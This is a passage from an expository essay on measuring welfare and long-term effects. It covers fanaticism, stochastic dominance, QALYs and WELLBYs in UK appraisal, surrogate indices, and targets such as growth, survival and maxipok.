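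Beckstead and Thomas repair the proposal by ordering outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the most extreme ones at each end, except to break ties. Someone still has to choose the cut-off. If it is 1 in 100,000, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of saving one life is better than a 0.9 in 100,000 chance of saving $10^{80}$ lives. A 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a large enough prize is also better than any sure gain, which hardly seems more sensible than the gambles the cut-off excludes.

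### Caution about risk

Ordinary caution doesn't prevent fanaticism. Suppose we value outcomes by the square root of their welfare. This favours the safe treatment in Zhao's outbreak, since $\sqrt{400} = 20$ and half of $\sqrt{1{,}000}$ is about 15.8. But project A's 100 units are worth 10, and a one-in-a-trillion chance of $x$ units is worth $\sqrt{x}/10^{12}$, which is larger than 10 once $x$ exceeds $10^{26}$. The square root raises the required prize from $10^{14}$ to $10^{26}$ units, but some finite prize will still be large enough unless the value we assign to welfare has an upper limit.

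The philosopher Lara Buchak developed another theory, which models caution by giving more weight to a gamble's worse outcomes. For instance, we might square the probability of the good outcome. A one-in-a-trillion chance then counts as 1 in $10^{24}$, and the prize again has to exceed $10^{26}$. But this caution also makes tiny chances of disaster count for more, so it is a poor defence against fanaticism about bad outcomes.

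### Relying on dominance

Tarsney has proposed using stochastic dominance to keep most of the conclusions of expected value reasoning without accepting every long shot. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of total welfare, and a higher chance of reaching some level. Choosing the dominant option is reasonable however cautious we are, as long as we prefer more welfare to less.

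Considered alone, neither of our two projects dominates the other. A is certain to yield 100 units and B has only a 10 per cent chance of yielding at least that much, but only B could yield 1,040. The total also depends on everything else that happens in the world, about which we are very uncertain. If we add this background uncertainty to both projects, one may dominate the other.

Suppose background welfare is independent of our choice and equally likely to be above or below some midpoint. Suppose also that its probability falls off exponentially in both directions and that its average distance from the midpoint is 1,000 units. The table compares the chances of reaching several levels of total welfare, measured from that midpoint.

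| Chance that the total is at least | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 83.36% | 83.44% |
| 0 | 54.76% | 55.00% |
| 1,000 | 20.33% | 22.43% |
| 2,000 | 7.48% | 8.25% |

B has the better chance at every other level too, so it dominates A. The 60 units that B gives up matter only if they make the difference between reaching a level and missing it. That is unlikely with so much uncertainty about everything else, and the 1-in-10 chance of 1,000 more units makes up for the risk.

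In the same model, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a prize never dominates A's 100 units, however large the prize, because such a small chance does less than a sure 100 to help us avoid very low totals. To dominate, the gamble would need at least about a 9.5 per cent chance of winning. Under dominance, we may therefore refuse or accept the long shot, whereas expected value requires us to accept it if the prize is large enough.

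This protects us less the more uncertain we are about the rest of the world. If the average distance from the midpoint were more than 100 trillion units instead of 1,000, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a large enough prize would dominate the sure 100. The shape of the uncertainty also matters. If background welfare followed a bell curve, whose extremes are much less probable, B would no longer dominate A, however wide the curve.

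## Measured stand-ins for present welfare

Nobody has built Edgeworth's hedonimeter, so an official choosing between a clinic and a road has to use data that someone can collect, such as incomes, prices and survey answers. Each is a proxy for welfare, meaning a quantity that we measure or maximise in its place.

With a single number, a finance ministry can rank the clinic against the road, or compare what another million pounds would achieve in two departments. Everyone can also see when a programme delivers less than its managers promised. Frayman, Krekel and colleagues argue in *Value for money* (2024) that the ratio of benefit to cost is the "key single number" for a government's spending decisions. The UK Treasury is more cautious. In the 2026 edition of its Green Book, it tells officials to put costs and benefits into pounds where they can, but not to reject a project merely because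 its ratio is low, since some of its benefits may have no price.

### How a proxy can differ from the real thing

The philosopher Sven Neth describes three kinds of proxy in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026):

- A proxy may cover only some of what matters. Someone who tracks their health by counting steps leaves out their eyesight and their sleep.
- It may cover everything but use the wrong weights. Suppose relief from pain matters three times as much as mobility, but a clinic simply adds its patients' scores for the two. A treatment that improves pain by 2 points then looks worse than one that improves mobility by 3, though their true values are 6 and 3.
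- It may be merely correlated with what matters. A council could judge how healthy a town is by its sales of running shoes, which are no part of anyone's health.

Official measures of welfare often have more than one of these faults.

### Income and willingness to pay

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of national income, records the scale of paid economic activity. Simon Kuznets developed the measure in the 1930s to study booms, slumps and unemployment, and warned that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred" from it. In *Wellbeing as the Goal for Society*, a chapter of their textbook, the economists Richard Layard and Jan-Emmanuel De Neve give two reasons why. GDP counts a pound as equally valuable whoever receives it, and it leaves out every source of welfare that people can't buy. Childcare, for example, adds to GDP when a nursery charges for it but not when a parent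 provides it.

GDP can still be a useful guide if it rises and falls with welfare. Britain's Office for National Statistics reports that average life satisfaction broadly tracked GDP per head before the pandemic and then diverged sharply. The link is also in doubt over longer periods. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin used surveys to argue that Americans had become no happier since the Second World War, despite enormous economic growth.

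Economists usually value a single project by estimating what people would pay for its effects. They start with market prices. For effects without a price, they may look at how much more a house costs near a park, or how far people travel to a free beach. If that fails, they ask people directly what they would pay.

The trouble is that rich people can pay more. The Green Book lets officials correct for this by multiplying each group's gains and losses by

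$$\left(\frac{\text{median income in the country}}{\text{median income in the group}}\right)^{1.3}.$$

The exponent is the same quantity as $\eta$ in the Ramsey rule. A group with half the median income gets a weight of about 2.46, and one with twice the median gets about 0.41.

These weights can reverse a decision. The policy that gave a landlord £1,000 and cost a tenant £600 passed Kaldor and Hicks's test. If the landlord belongs to the richer of these groups and the tenant to the poorer, the weighted gain is £406 and the weighted loss is £1,477, so the policy fails. Weighting brings back the comparison between people that Kaldor and Hicks had tried to avoid. Officials who use the weights must also show the unweighted figures.

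Weighting by income doesn't help when people misjudge what is good for them or don't know that a product is harmful. It also doesn't include people who live abroad. Sidgwick's objective counts them, but the Green Book defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom.

### Quality-adjusted life-years

Health services often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. To count QALYs, we multiply each year of life by a weight for the person's health, where 1 is perfect health and 0 is as bad as being dead. States worse than being dead have negative weights.

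The best-known user in England is NICE, which advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) explains where the weights come from. Patients fill in a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each question has five answers, so there are 3,125 possible states of health. A statistical model turns each set of answers into a weight.

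The model uses the preferences of the general public. *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* describes how interviewers measured these preferences with a method called time trade-off. If someone says that ten years with severe pain would be as good as six years in perfect health, that person's weight for the state is 0.6. Many respondents have never been in the state in question, so Sidgwick's doubts about comparing imagined feelings apply too.

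Suppose two drugs each cost £60,000 per patient. The first raises a patient's health weight from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years. The second leaves the weight at 0.5 but adds four years of life. Each produces 2 QALYs, at £30,000 per QALY. NICE now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000, so both have a reasonable chance of approval. Now suppose a new survey of the public raises the worse state's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 and the better state's from 0.7 to 0.73.

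| | QALYs, old weights | Cost per QALY | QALYs, new weights | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug that improves health | 2 | £30,000 | 1.3 | about £46,000 |
| Drug that extends life | 2 | £30,000 | 2.4 | £25,000 |

The first drug is now too expensive and the second is a bargain, though neither does anything different for patients.

These figures are invented, but NICE has just made a change of this kind. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that NICE confirmed the new weights on 27 August. They are higher for nearly every health state and rise most for the severe ones, so extra years in poor health count for more and improvements in health count for less. *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* recalculates 39 past decisions to see the effect. Cancer drugs that extend life produced 12.5 per cent more QALYs on average, while non-cancer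 drugs that improve quality of life without extending it produced 37.5 per cent fewer. The median cost per QALY in this second group, which includes treatments for migraine and psoriasis, rose by 59 per cent.

The old EQ-5D weights came from interviews in the early 1990s. NICE considers the new ones more accurate, which would mean it spent years using a proxy with the wrong weights. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) notes that the new weights also give more importance to anxiety and depression. Both the interview methods and the public's attitudes changed between the two sets, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference each explains.

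QALYs also leave out a good deal, since the questionnaire has no questions about friendship, safety or money. The calculation could include a patient's carers, but only 4 per cent of the technology appraisals NICE published up to 2022 did so. NICE multiplies the QALYs from treating some severe conditions by 1.2 or 1.7, so it doesn't simply maximise the total. This resembles the extra weight that prioritarians give to the worse off.

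### Wellbeing-adjusted life-years

Since 2011 the Office for National Statistics has asked large samples of people in Britain, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer on a scale from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely". A wellbeing-adjusted life-year, or WELLBY, is a change of one point on this scale for one person for one year. In *The WELLBY*, Frijters, Krekel and colleagues (2024) propose using it to choose policies and to measure a country's progress.

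HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a programme raises someone's life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, the benefit is £2,600 a year. The guidance dates from 2021 but is still in force. When an MP asked in June 2026 about plans to update it, the Chancellor referred to the existing text and announced no replacement (Hansard). Analysts have to adjust the £13,000 for inflation and growth, and *Social impact made simpler* (2024) gives an adjusted value of £15,300 for 2024.

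The £13,000 value of a WELLBY is the midpoint of two estimates. One starts from the Treasury's value for a QALY, which was £70,158 in 2019 prices. People with no health problems rate their lives at about 8 on average, and the Treasury assumes that a life at 1 is as bad as being dead, so a QALY is worth 7 WELLBYs and a WELLBY about £10,000. The other estimate comes from an experiment in which people chose between combinations of income and life satisfaction. For someone on average earnings, it implies about £15,600 per WELLBY. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing discussion paper* (2021) gives the final sample as 282 people, which is small for a figure that could influence billions of pounds of spending.

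The assumption about being dead also sets the zero point. A small British survey put that point at about 2, which would raise the lower estimate from £10,000 to £11,700. The Treasury thought 2 might be too high, because many more people report a score of 2 or below than take their own lives. This evidence has the same weakness as Sidgwick's appeal to the fear of death, since people may go on living when their lives are bad for them.

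Adding WELLBYs also requires two assumptions about how people use the scale, both stated in the guidance. The first is that the steps are equal, so going from 3 to 4 is as large an improvement as going from 7 to 8. Suppose one scheme moves 100 people from 3 to 4, and another moves 120 people from 7 to 8. The second scheme produces 20 more WELLBYs. But if the step from 3 to 4 is really one and a half times as large as the step from 7 to 8, the first scheme produces the greater improvement, by 150 to 120.

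The guidance also assumes that a point represents the same amount of welfare for everyone. Ana may only give answers from 4 to 8, while Ben uses the whole scale. If their welfare varies equally, an improvement that raises Ben's answer by 5 points will raise Ana's by only 2. A programme for people like Ben then looks more than twice as good as an identical programme for people like Ana.

A hedonist would also object that people answer the question by judging their lives, and may do this by comparing themselves with their neighbours or with what they once hoped for. Someone can enjoy nearly every day and still be dissatisfied. The ONS also asks how happy people felt yesterday, which is closer to what Sidgwick wanted to know, but the Treasury has no standard money value for the answers.

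### When two measures disagree

Anglian Water, a company in the east of England, paid for research on how much floods harm its customers. The researchers linked real floods to life-satisfaction surveys, and the Treasury uses the results as an example. Using WELLBYs, it puts the harm per property at £145,220 for a sewer flood inside the home and £16,375 for one outside it. When surveys asked customers what they would pay to avoid such floods, the figures were £101,500 and £7,200.

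Now suppose the company can afford to prevent either ten floods outside or one inside.

| | Ten floods outside | One flood inside | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | £72,000 | £101,500 | Inside |
| WELLBYs | £163,750 | £145,220 | Outside |

The Treasury suggests that the figures differ because the surveys asked about a hypothetical reduction in risk, whereas the WELLBY estimates concern floods that people had experienced. That counts in favour of the WELLBY figures. But flooded streets may differ from unflooded ones in ways that the researchers couldn't observe, and the surveys have the advantage that respondents were thinking about floods when they answered.

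QALYs and WELLBYs can disagree even more sharply. Suppose a pain clinic and a befriending scheme for lonely people cost the same and their effects last a year. The clinic raises the health weights of 100 patients by 0.2 and their life satisfaction by 0.3 points, a gain of 20 QALYs and 30 WELLBYs. The befriending scheme raises the health weights of 200 people by 0.02 and their life satisfaction by 0.5 points, a gain of 4 QALYs and 100 WELLBYs.

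| | Pain clinic | Befriending scheme |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 20 | 4 |
| WELLBYs | 30 | 100 |

The Treasury tells analysts to keep using QALYs where they already provide a sound value. One team might therefore value the clinic at £70,158 per QALY while another values the befriending scheme at £13,000 per WELLBY. The clinic's benefit would then be about £1.4 million and the scheme's £1.3 million, even though the clinic does less than a third as much for life satisfaction. Converting everything to pounds doesn't make the measures consistent, because the exchange rate of 7 WELLBYs per QALY is an average that may be badly wrong for a particular illness.

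Layard, in *A waste of taxpayers' money?*, describes what would happen if a government ranked its spending by wellbeing per pound. Roads and bridges, which governments often build to promote growth, would rank lower. More police in the community would rank high, with benefits of up to 12 times their cost, and expanding talking therapies would more than pay for itself within two years.

### What the answers might leave out

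Dan Benjamin, Kristen Cooper, Ori Heffetz and Miles Kimball support collecting such surveys, but don't think a single question is ready to compete with traditional economic indicators. In *National Well-Being Indexes and Goodhart's Law*, which Kimball posted after they cut it from a published reply to Layard and others, they warned about making life satisfaction a target. If people's answers give less weight to the future, or to the welfare of people in other countries, than their preferences do, a government that maximises life satisfaction may spend too little on education and foreign aid. The index would rise but become a worse guide to what people care about.

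They present this as a possibility, and their evidence concerns income. In a 2012 study, Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones described choices to people, such as one between a well-paid job and a job that leaves more time for sleep. People were more likely to choose the option with the higher income than to predict that it would make them more satisfied. The study compared people's choices with their own forecasts, so bad forecasting doesn't explain this gap. They seem to have wanted something from the money besides their own satisfaction. Whether that is part of their welfare depends on the theory of welfare, as it did for the brother who pays for his sister's studies.

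The objection about the future depends on which total a government maximises. Suppose it can fund either parks, which add 50 WELLBYs this year, or nursery schools, which add 30 this year and another 60 in 20 years' time. A minister who aims to maximise this year's survey results will choose the parks. Layard and De Neve would also count future years' WELLBYs, discounted by 1.5 per cent a year for uncertainty. The schools' later benefit is then worth about 44, which brings their total to 74, compared with 50 for the parks. This answers the objection in principle, but the 60 has to be forecast because it can't yet be measured by a survey.

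A national index is at fault for not surveying people in other countries. For a utilitarian, the answers of strangers abroad should reflect their own welfare. Ana's answer doesn't need to reflect it too, and including it there as well would count it twice.

### The case for life satisfaction

Layard and De Neve argue that a government needs one overall aim to choose coherently, and that health, income and education are good because of what they do for people's experience of life. In life satisfaction surveys, people can weigh these things for themselves. Researchers can then see how much unemployment or chronic pain lowers the answers, without asking anyone to guess the effect. Layard and De Neve admit that every ethical theory has problems, and challenge critics to name a better criterion.

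One criticism is that people adapt to hardship, so someone who has been poor or ill for years may report being fairly satisfied and lose their claim to help. Layard and De Neve reply that fortunate people adapt too, so they would also lose less from redistribution than we might expect. This is a fair point about moving money from rich to poor, but it is less helpful for illness. Someone who loses a leg and two years later again rates their life at 7 may feel as good as before, or may now mean something different by 7.

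Evidence on how people use these scales is mixed. In 2022 Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald reported on surveys that had followed several hundred thousand people in Germany, Britain and Australia. The lower people rated their job, home or relationship, the more likely they were to leave it, and this likelihood rose in nearly a straight line as ratings fell. We would expect this if the steps on the scale are roughly equal, but it isn't proof, because the inference assumes that the urge to leave grows evenly with dissatisfaction. Sidgwick had warned against measuring feelings by how strongly they move us.

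The assumption that a point means the same for everyone has less support. In 2023 Benjamin, Cooper, Heffetz, Kimball and Jiannan Zhou asked more than 3,000 people calibration questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. People used the scales in substantially different ways, and the differences were related to characteristics such as age and education, so they won't always average out when we compare groups. Correcting for them changed some results. The way a survey is run can also affect the answers. The Treasury's guidance advises against comparing answers from telephone and face-to-face interviews, and against putting the wellbeing questions after questions on a topic that could influence the answers.

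Life satisfaction is probably the best single measure for programmes that noticeably change people's daily lives. It covers more than income or health does, and it draws on experience instead of prediction. It works badly for small changes in risk. Suppose a road-safety scheme lowers the yearly chance of death by one in a million for each of 10 million drivers. It saves about ten lives a year, but hardly anyone will report a different level of life satisfaction. An analyst has to count those lives separately, and can value each lost year in WELLBYs only after choosing a zero level, the score at which a year of life counts for nothing. For someone with a score of 8, a lost year is worth 7 WELLBYs if the zero level is 1, and 6 if it is 2.

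## Measured stand-ins for remote effects

A government that surveys people's satisfaction this year can't survey the people who will live in 2226. Even effects ten years away come too late to inform a decision someone has to make now. People who care about later effects therefore track something they can observe sooner. Doctors who want to know whether an operation prolongs life measure the tumour, and education officials look at test scores instead of waiting to see what pupils earn at forty.

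### The surrogate index

Statisticians call an early outcome a surrogate when it stands in for a late one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into a single prediction. They need two sets of data. One comes from a trial of a new programme, where researchers know who took part and how everyone was doing soon afterwards, but not how things turned out in the long run. The other consists of older records about different people, with both early and late outcomes. The method has three steps:

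1. Fit a model to the older records that predicts the late outcome from the early ones.
2. Apply the model to everyone in the trial. The prediction for each person is that person's surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index of the people outside the programme from the average index of the people in it.

In the simplest case, the estimated effect on the late outcome is

$$\hat\tau = \sum_j \gamma_j\,\Delta S_j,$$

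where $\Delta S_j$ is the programme's effect on early outcome $j$, and $\gamma_j$ is how much the late outcome rises with each unit of it in the older records. Suppose a tutoring programme raises children's maths scores by 4 points and their reading scores by 2. In the older records, each point in maths goes with an extra £150 a year in earnings at age 30, and each point in reading with an extra £100. The index predicts that tutoring will raise earnings by $4 \times 150 + 2 \times 100 = 800$ pounds a year.

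This is right on average if three assumptions hold:

- Chance decided who took part in the trial, at least among people with the same recorded characteristics.
- Early outcomes predict the late outcome in the same way in the trial as in the older records.
- Once we know someone's early outcomes and recorded characteristics, learning whether they took part tells us nothing more about their late outcome.

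The last assumption, known as surrogacy, is usually the hardest to defend. It requires every effect of the programme on later earnings to pass through the test scores. But tutoring may also make children more confident, which the tests don't measure. If this adds £500 a year to the £800 that the index predicts, the true effect is £1,300 and the index misses more than a third of it. Or the extra hours may put children off school, so that they leave earlier and earn £1,000 a year less. The true effect is then a loss of £200 a year, though the index still predicts a gain.

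Surrogacy can also fail without a hidden channel, if an unrecorded trait affects both the early and the late outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how this can give the estimated effect the wrong sign. Suppose a streaming service changes its home page. A thousand loyal subscribers each watch three hours more a week, while a thousand wavering subscribers each watch one hour less and some of them cancel. Total viewing rises by 2,000 hours a week, so an index based on viewing predicts that more people will keep their subscriptions, but fewer do. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for cases where traits like loyalty are unrecorded.

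Help given to people in the older records can also distort the index. If universities gave scholarships to pupils with high scores, the estimated benefit of a high score will include the benefits of the scholarship. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) points out that the index will then tend to overestimate a new programme's benefits.

Using more surrogates usually helps. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company that judges its advertisements by clicks, because people who clicked on its informative advertisements often went on to buy something. Clickbait also gets clicks, but it doesn't make anyone want the product. If the company also measures how long people stay on its website, it is less likely to mistake clickbait for effective advertising. Still, researchers can never tell from the two data sets whether the assumptions hold, because no one's record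 includes the programme, the early outcomes and the late outcome together. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices that have matched the results of long trials.

Athey and colleagues ran their own test of the index on a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. Without using this result, they fitted a model to records from three other places in California and applied it to Riverside's early results. The index came to 1.1 points with data from the first three months and 6.1 points with data from the first eighteen. Assuming that the effect seen in those eighteen months would continue would have given 11.7 points, which is too high because the effect faded. The test was a little easier than it sounds, because the nine-year average includes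 the first eighteen months, which by themselves account for about 2 of the 6.4 points.

### A test on nine trials

Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) tested the index on nine randomised trials in Latin America, South Asia and East Africa in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*. The programmes included cash grants, deworming pills and psychotherapy, and late outcomes were measured 5 to 20 years after the programmes began. For each trial, they fitted a model to data on people outside the programme, used it to predict everyone's late outcomes, and compared the predicted effect with the real one. They did this for many outcomes and with ten versions of the method.

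All ten versions underestimated the effects on average. To put different outcomes on one scale, Bernard and colleagues divided each effect by the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from one another. The average real effect was 0.105 standard deviations, and their preferred version underestimated it by 0.05, or about half. The underestimate tended to be larger where the programme had done more good. A real effect of 0.3 would typically be estimated at about 0.09.

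Missing channels would explain this if they mostly work in the same direction as the measured ones. Deworming may raise a child's later income through schooling, which a survey can record easily, and through social skills, which it may miss. Bernard and colleagues also attribute it to the prediction step. A model fitted to keep its errors small avoids extreme predictions, so its predictions for people who did unusually well are too close to the average. If the programme made them do well, the estimate misses part of its effect.

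Surprisingly, adding background characteristics such as family wealth generally made the estimates worse. Wealthier children are more likely both to finish school and to go to university, so a model that ignores wealth exaggerates how much finishing school matters. Here the exaggeration seems to have offset part of the shortfall, but Bernard and colleagues advise against relying on two errors to cancel. They also found no sign that the index works better when the model predicts late outcomes more accurately. A model can predict people's incomes very well from things the programme doesn't change.

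The index did have one clear advantage, which is that its estimates were less noisy. Their standard errors, which measure how much an estimate varies by chance, averaged 52 per cent of those from the real late outcomes. People's incomes after ten years depend on illness, luck and many other things unrelated to the programme, and the index leaves most of this out. Whether that makes up for the bias depends on the size of the trial. Suppose the standard error from the real outcomes is 0.10. With a standard error of 0.052 and a bias of 0.05, the typical error of the index is

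$$\sqrt{0.052^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.072,$$

so the index is more accurate than waiting for the real results. In a larger trial, where the standard error from the real outcomes is 0.04, the typical error of the index is about 0.054, and waiting is better.

Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That claim seems too strong for any single programme. The bias varied considerably between cases, and if it is normally distributed with the mean and spread they report, the index exceeds the true effect more than a quarter of the time.

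An error of this size could easily change a decision. If an index predicted only half of project B's expected late gain of 100 units, B's total would drop from 140 to 90, below A's. B's gain is also 200 years away, ten times the length of the longest of these trials. Bernard and colleagues expected the bias to grow with the gap between early and late outcomes, but their evidence was inconclusive. Researchers usually follow up programmes whose early effects look likely to last, which may make long-range prediction look easier than it is.

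In an earlier talk about one of the trials, which paid Colombian families to keep their children in school, Bernard reported that the method depended on a single surrogate, university enrolment after eight years. Without it, records of who attended and finished secondary school were not enough to predict who would be at university or have graduated after twelve years. He concluded that we should be very sceptical of claims to predict effects 50 or 100 years ahead.

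Online companies have much more data, but they use it to predict their own success rather than anyone's welfare. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop for 26 experts from online platforms and universities. The experts thought that early and late effects usually have the same sign. In 200 experiments at Netflix, for example, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95 per cent of the time. In one exception, Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, who were more active after a month but less active after two years. The experts agreed that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment, but such experiments can't measure effects over the next few centuries.

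### Two questions about a distant target

No older records link an early outcome to one centuries later. So someone who wants to help people 200 years from now has to choose a target, such as national income or the chance that humanity survives, and argue that it is connected with those people's welfare.

DiGiovanni, in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, sets out two questions about such targets, crediting the framework to Anni Leskelä. Would more of the target make the future better? And would the proposed act produce more of it, without side effects that might outweigh the gain? We can write the change in total welfare as

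$$\Delta W = \beta\,\Delta T + e,$$

where $\Delta T$ is the act's effect on the target, $\beta$ is the welfare that each unit of the target adds, and $e$ covers all the effects that bypass the target. For a programme like tutoring, older records provide an estimate of $\beta$, the trial measures $\Delta T$, and surrogacy amounts to assuming that $e$ is zero. Over several centuries we may not even know whether $\beta$ is positive, and $e$ probably includes effects that nobody has thought of.

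It's easy to agree that a goal is good and forget to ask whether an action advances it. Nearly everyone who hears about an asteroid survey agrees that avoiding extinction would be good, but the survey could make extinction more likely. Thorstad mentions the worry that finding asteroids will lead to research on deflecting them, and that deflection technology could be more dangerous than the asteroids. If the survey lowers the risk of extinction by 2 in a billion and the research raises it by 3 in a billion, the overall risk rises by 1 in a billion. DiGiovanni has a similar worry that efforts to make AI safer could make AI companies complacent.

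### Economic growth

In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), Cowen proposes sustained economic growth as the target. He thinks it plausible that we should not discount later welfare at all, and his argument relies on compounding. If income per person grows by 1 per cent a year, it takes about 393 years to rise from $500 to $25,000, but at 5 per cent it takes about 80. Richer societies can also afford better health care and more leisure, and every later generation inherits the gains. Cowen thinks that benefits this large stand out against all the effects we can't predict.

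His measure of wealth adds leisure, unpaid work at home and the environment to GDP, and he would not violate basic human rights to increase it. These additions correct some of GDP's omissions but make the target harder to measure. Thorstad also notes in passing that growth may be among the best things for people in the near future too, so the effort would not be wasted if the distant benefits never arrived.

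The link between economic growth and welfare weakens as people get richer. If $\eta$, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value, is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare. If it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and all further growth combined can't add more than twice as much as the next doubling. Growth can also harm those who don't share in it. Anyone who counts animals' welfare, as Sidgwick did, has to subtract the suffering on factory farms, which have expanded as people became able to afford more meat.

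A more serious problem is that growth can bring dangerous technology. In *Existential risk and growth*, Leopold Aschenbrenner models an economy in which the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe first rises with growth and then falls, as people become rich enough to spend more on safety. In this model, faster growth increases the risk at first but shortens the dangerous period. This is a reason to favour growth only if the model is right about how much people will spend on safety and we survive the peak in risk.

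Finally, growth may have a limit. Suppose the economy eventually reaches its maximum productivity and stays there for a million years. Reaching it ten years sooner would add roughly ten years at that level, or one part in 100,000 of the total. Lowering the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would be worth as much.

### Survival

Bostrom used an argument of this kind in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) to conclude that utilitarians should care much more about whether humanity has a great future than about how soon it begins. In 2002 he had proposed a rule called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

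Let $p$ be the probability of avoiding such a catastrophe and $F$ the expected value of the future if we do. If a future after a catastrophe is worth about zero, the expected value of the future is

$$V = pF.$$

If $F$ is positive and nothing we do affects it, maximising $p$ also maximises $V$. The rule is then a very good proxy, and we can use it without predicting what people will do over the next million years.

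But $F$ might not be positive. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, state openly that they assume extinction would be very bad, at least in expectation, and Thorstad notes that on some views humanity's survival has no value or negative value. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the surviving future is worth 100 and a 30 per cent chance that it is full of suffering and worth −300. Then

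$$F = 0.7 \times 100 - 0.3 \times 300 = -20,$$

and making survival more likely lowers expected welfare. These numbers are gloomier than most people's, but anyone who adopts survival as a target is relying on different ones.

Even if we are confident that $F$ is positive, raising it may be more important than raising $p$. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance of survival and a surviving future that is only 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Eliminating every risk to survival would raise $V$ from 8 to 10 per cent of the best feasible value, a gain of 2 points. Making any surviving future as good as possible would instead raise $V$ from 8 to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points. Raising $F$ from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

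MacAskill adds that a world that only just avoids extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average. This makes saving it less valuable than the calculation suggests.

The two gains differ by a factor of 36, but nobody can choose to solve either problem completely, so the comparison that matters is how much a given effort changes $p$ or $F$. MacAskill acknowledges that $F$ is probably harder to change, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority. His 10 per cent estimate of $F$ also depends on his standard of comparison, a future so good that we would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing better. Someone who thinks that most surviving futures would come close to that standard should put $F$ much higher and concentrate on survival.

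In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) make a related argument against Bostrom's rule. They say it implicitly assumes that most futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. They expect values, institutions and the distribution of power to become locked in during the coming century, perhaps leaving the future's value between these extremes. Suppose one constitution for a world government gives a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe and reaching a future worth 50, and another gives an 89 per cent chance of reaching one worth 80. Maxipok favours the first, although its expected value is 45 and the second's is about 71.

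A reader who commented on *Against Maxipok* replied that most lock-ins with a large, predictable effect would leave us with less than a tenth of the value we could otherwise have had, so they would count as existential catastrophes themselves. This may save the maxipok rule, but broadening the definition of catastrophe makes the rule less helpful to someone looking for a simpler target than welfare. We can check whether humanity still exists, but we can't check whether it has lost nine tenths of its potential without first working out how good the alternatives were.

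### Open options

If we don't know what a good future looks like, we could leave the choice to people who will know more. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, discuss "meta" options, such as funding research or saving money for later. MacAskill has since proposed aiming for "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks it would probably have very little existential risk, many competing moral views and careful ways of making major decisions. One way to move towards it is to make commitments explicitly temporary, such as a treaty on who owns other planets that expires unless people renew it.

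The value of waiting depends on who will decide and how well. Suppose a society must eventually choose between two constitutions, one worth 100 units and the other nothing. Today we can only guess, so choosing now is worth 50 on average. If waiting loses 10 units and later people will choose correctly nine times in ten, waiting is worth $0.9 \times 100 - 10 = 80$. If they will know no more than we do, it is worth only 40. It could be worth even less if the people in power by then prefer the worse constitution because it suits them.

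More options are not always better, either. A constitution that forbids slavery removes an option from later generations, and few people would regret that. A dictator who wants to keep every option open also keeps the option of never giving up power. Later people benefit from having good options and being able to choose well between them, which is much harder to measure than the number of options.

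DiGiovanni's second question also applies here. A temporary treaty is supposed to give later people a chance to improve it, but the uncertainty might encourage countries to seize what they can before it expires. Money saved for later generations gives them more choices only if nobody steals or wastes it first.

### Everyday choices

Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose view about dinner-table conversation Thorstad cites as an extreme case, proposed that everyday choices could serve proxy goals for the value of the far future. *Everyday longtermism* gives the example of Bob, a primary school teacher who helps his pupils to see themselves as moral actors and rewards clear thinking. Bob can see whether the children reason more carefully by the summer, though he can't observe how his teaching affects people in 2226.

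In the discussion that followed, Cotton-Barratt explained that the proposal relies on indirect effects more than about 50 years away mattering more, in expectation, than the effects we can observe directly. This doesn't require an enormous future, but it is still a strong claim, given the surrogate index's difficulties over much shorter periods.

One commenter, a former teacher, thought Bob would do more good by giving more money and choosing charities more carefully, because it is very hard for a teacher to have a large, lasting effect on how pupils think. The commenter added that people who feel they have done their share in the classroom may do less elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt largely accepted the comparison with giving. He estimated very roughly that Bob's efforts would match a donation only once people were spending between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year on improving the long-term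 future, when the best uses for more money would have run out. He still thought small choices were worth discussing, partly because they let people practise this kind of judgement.

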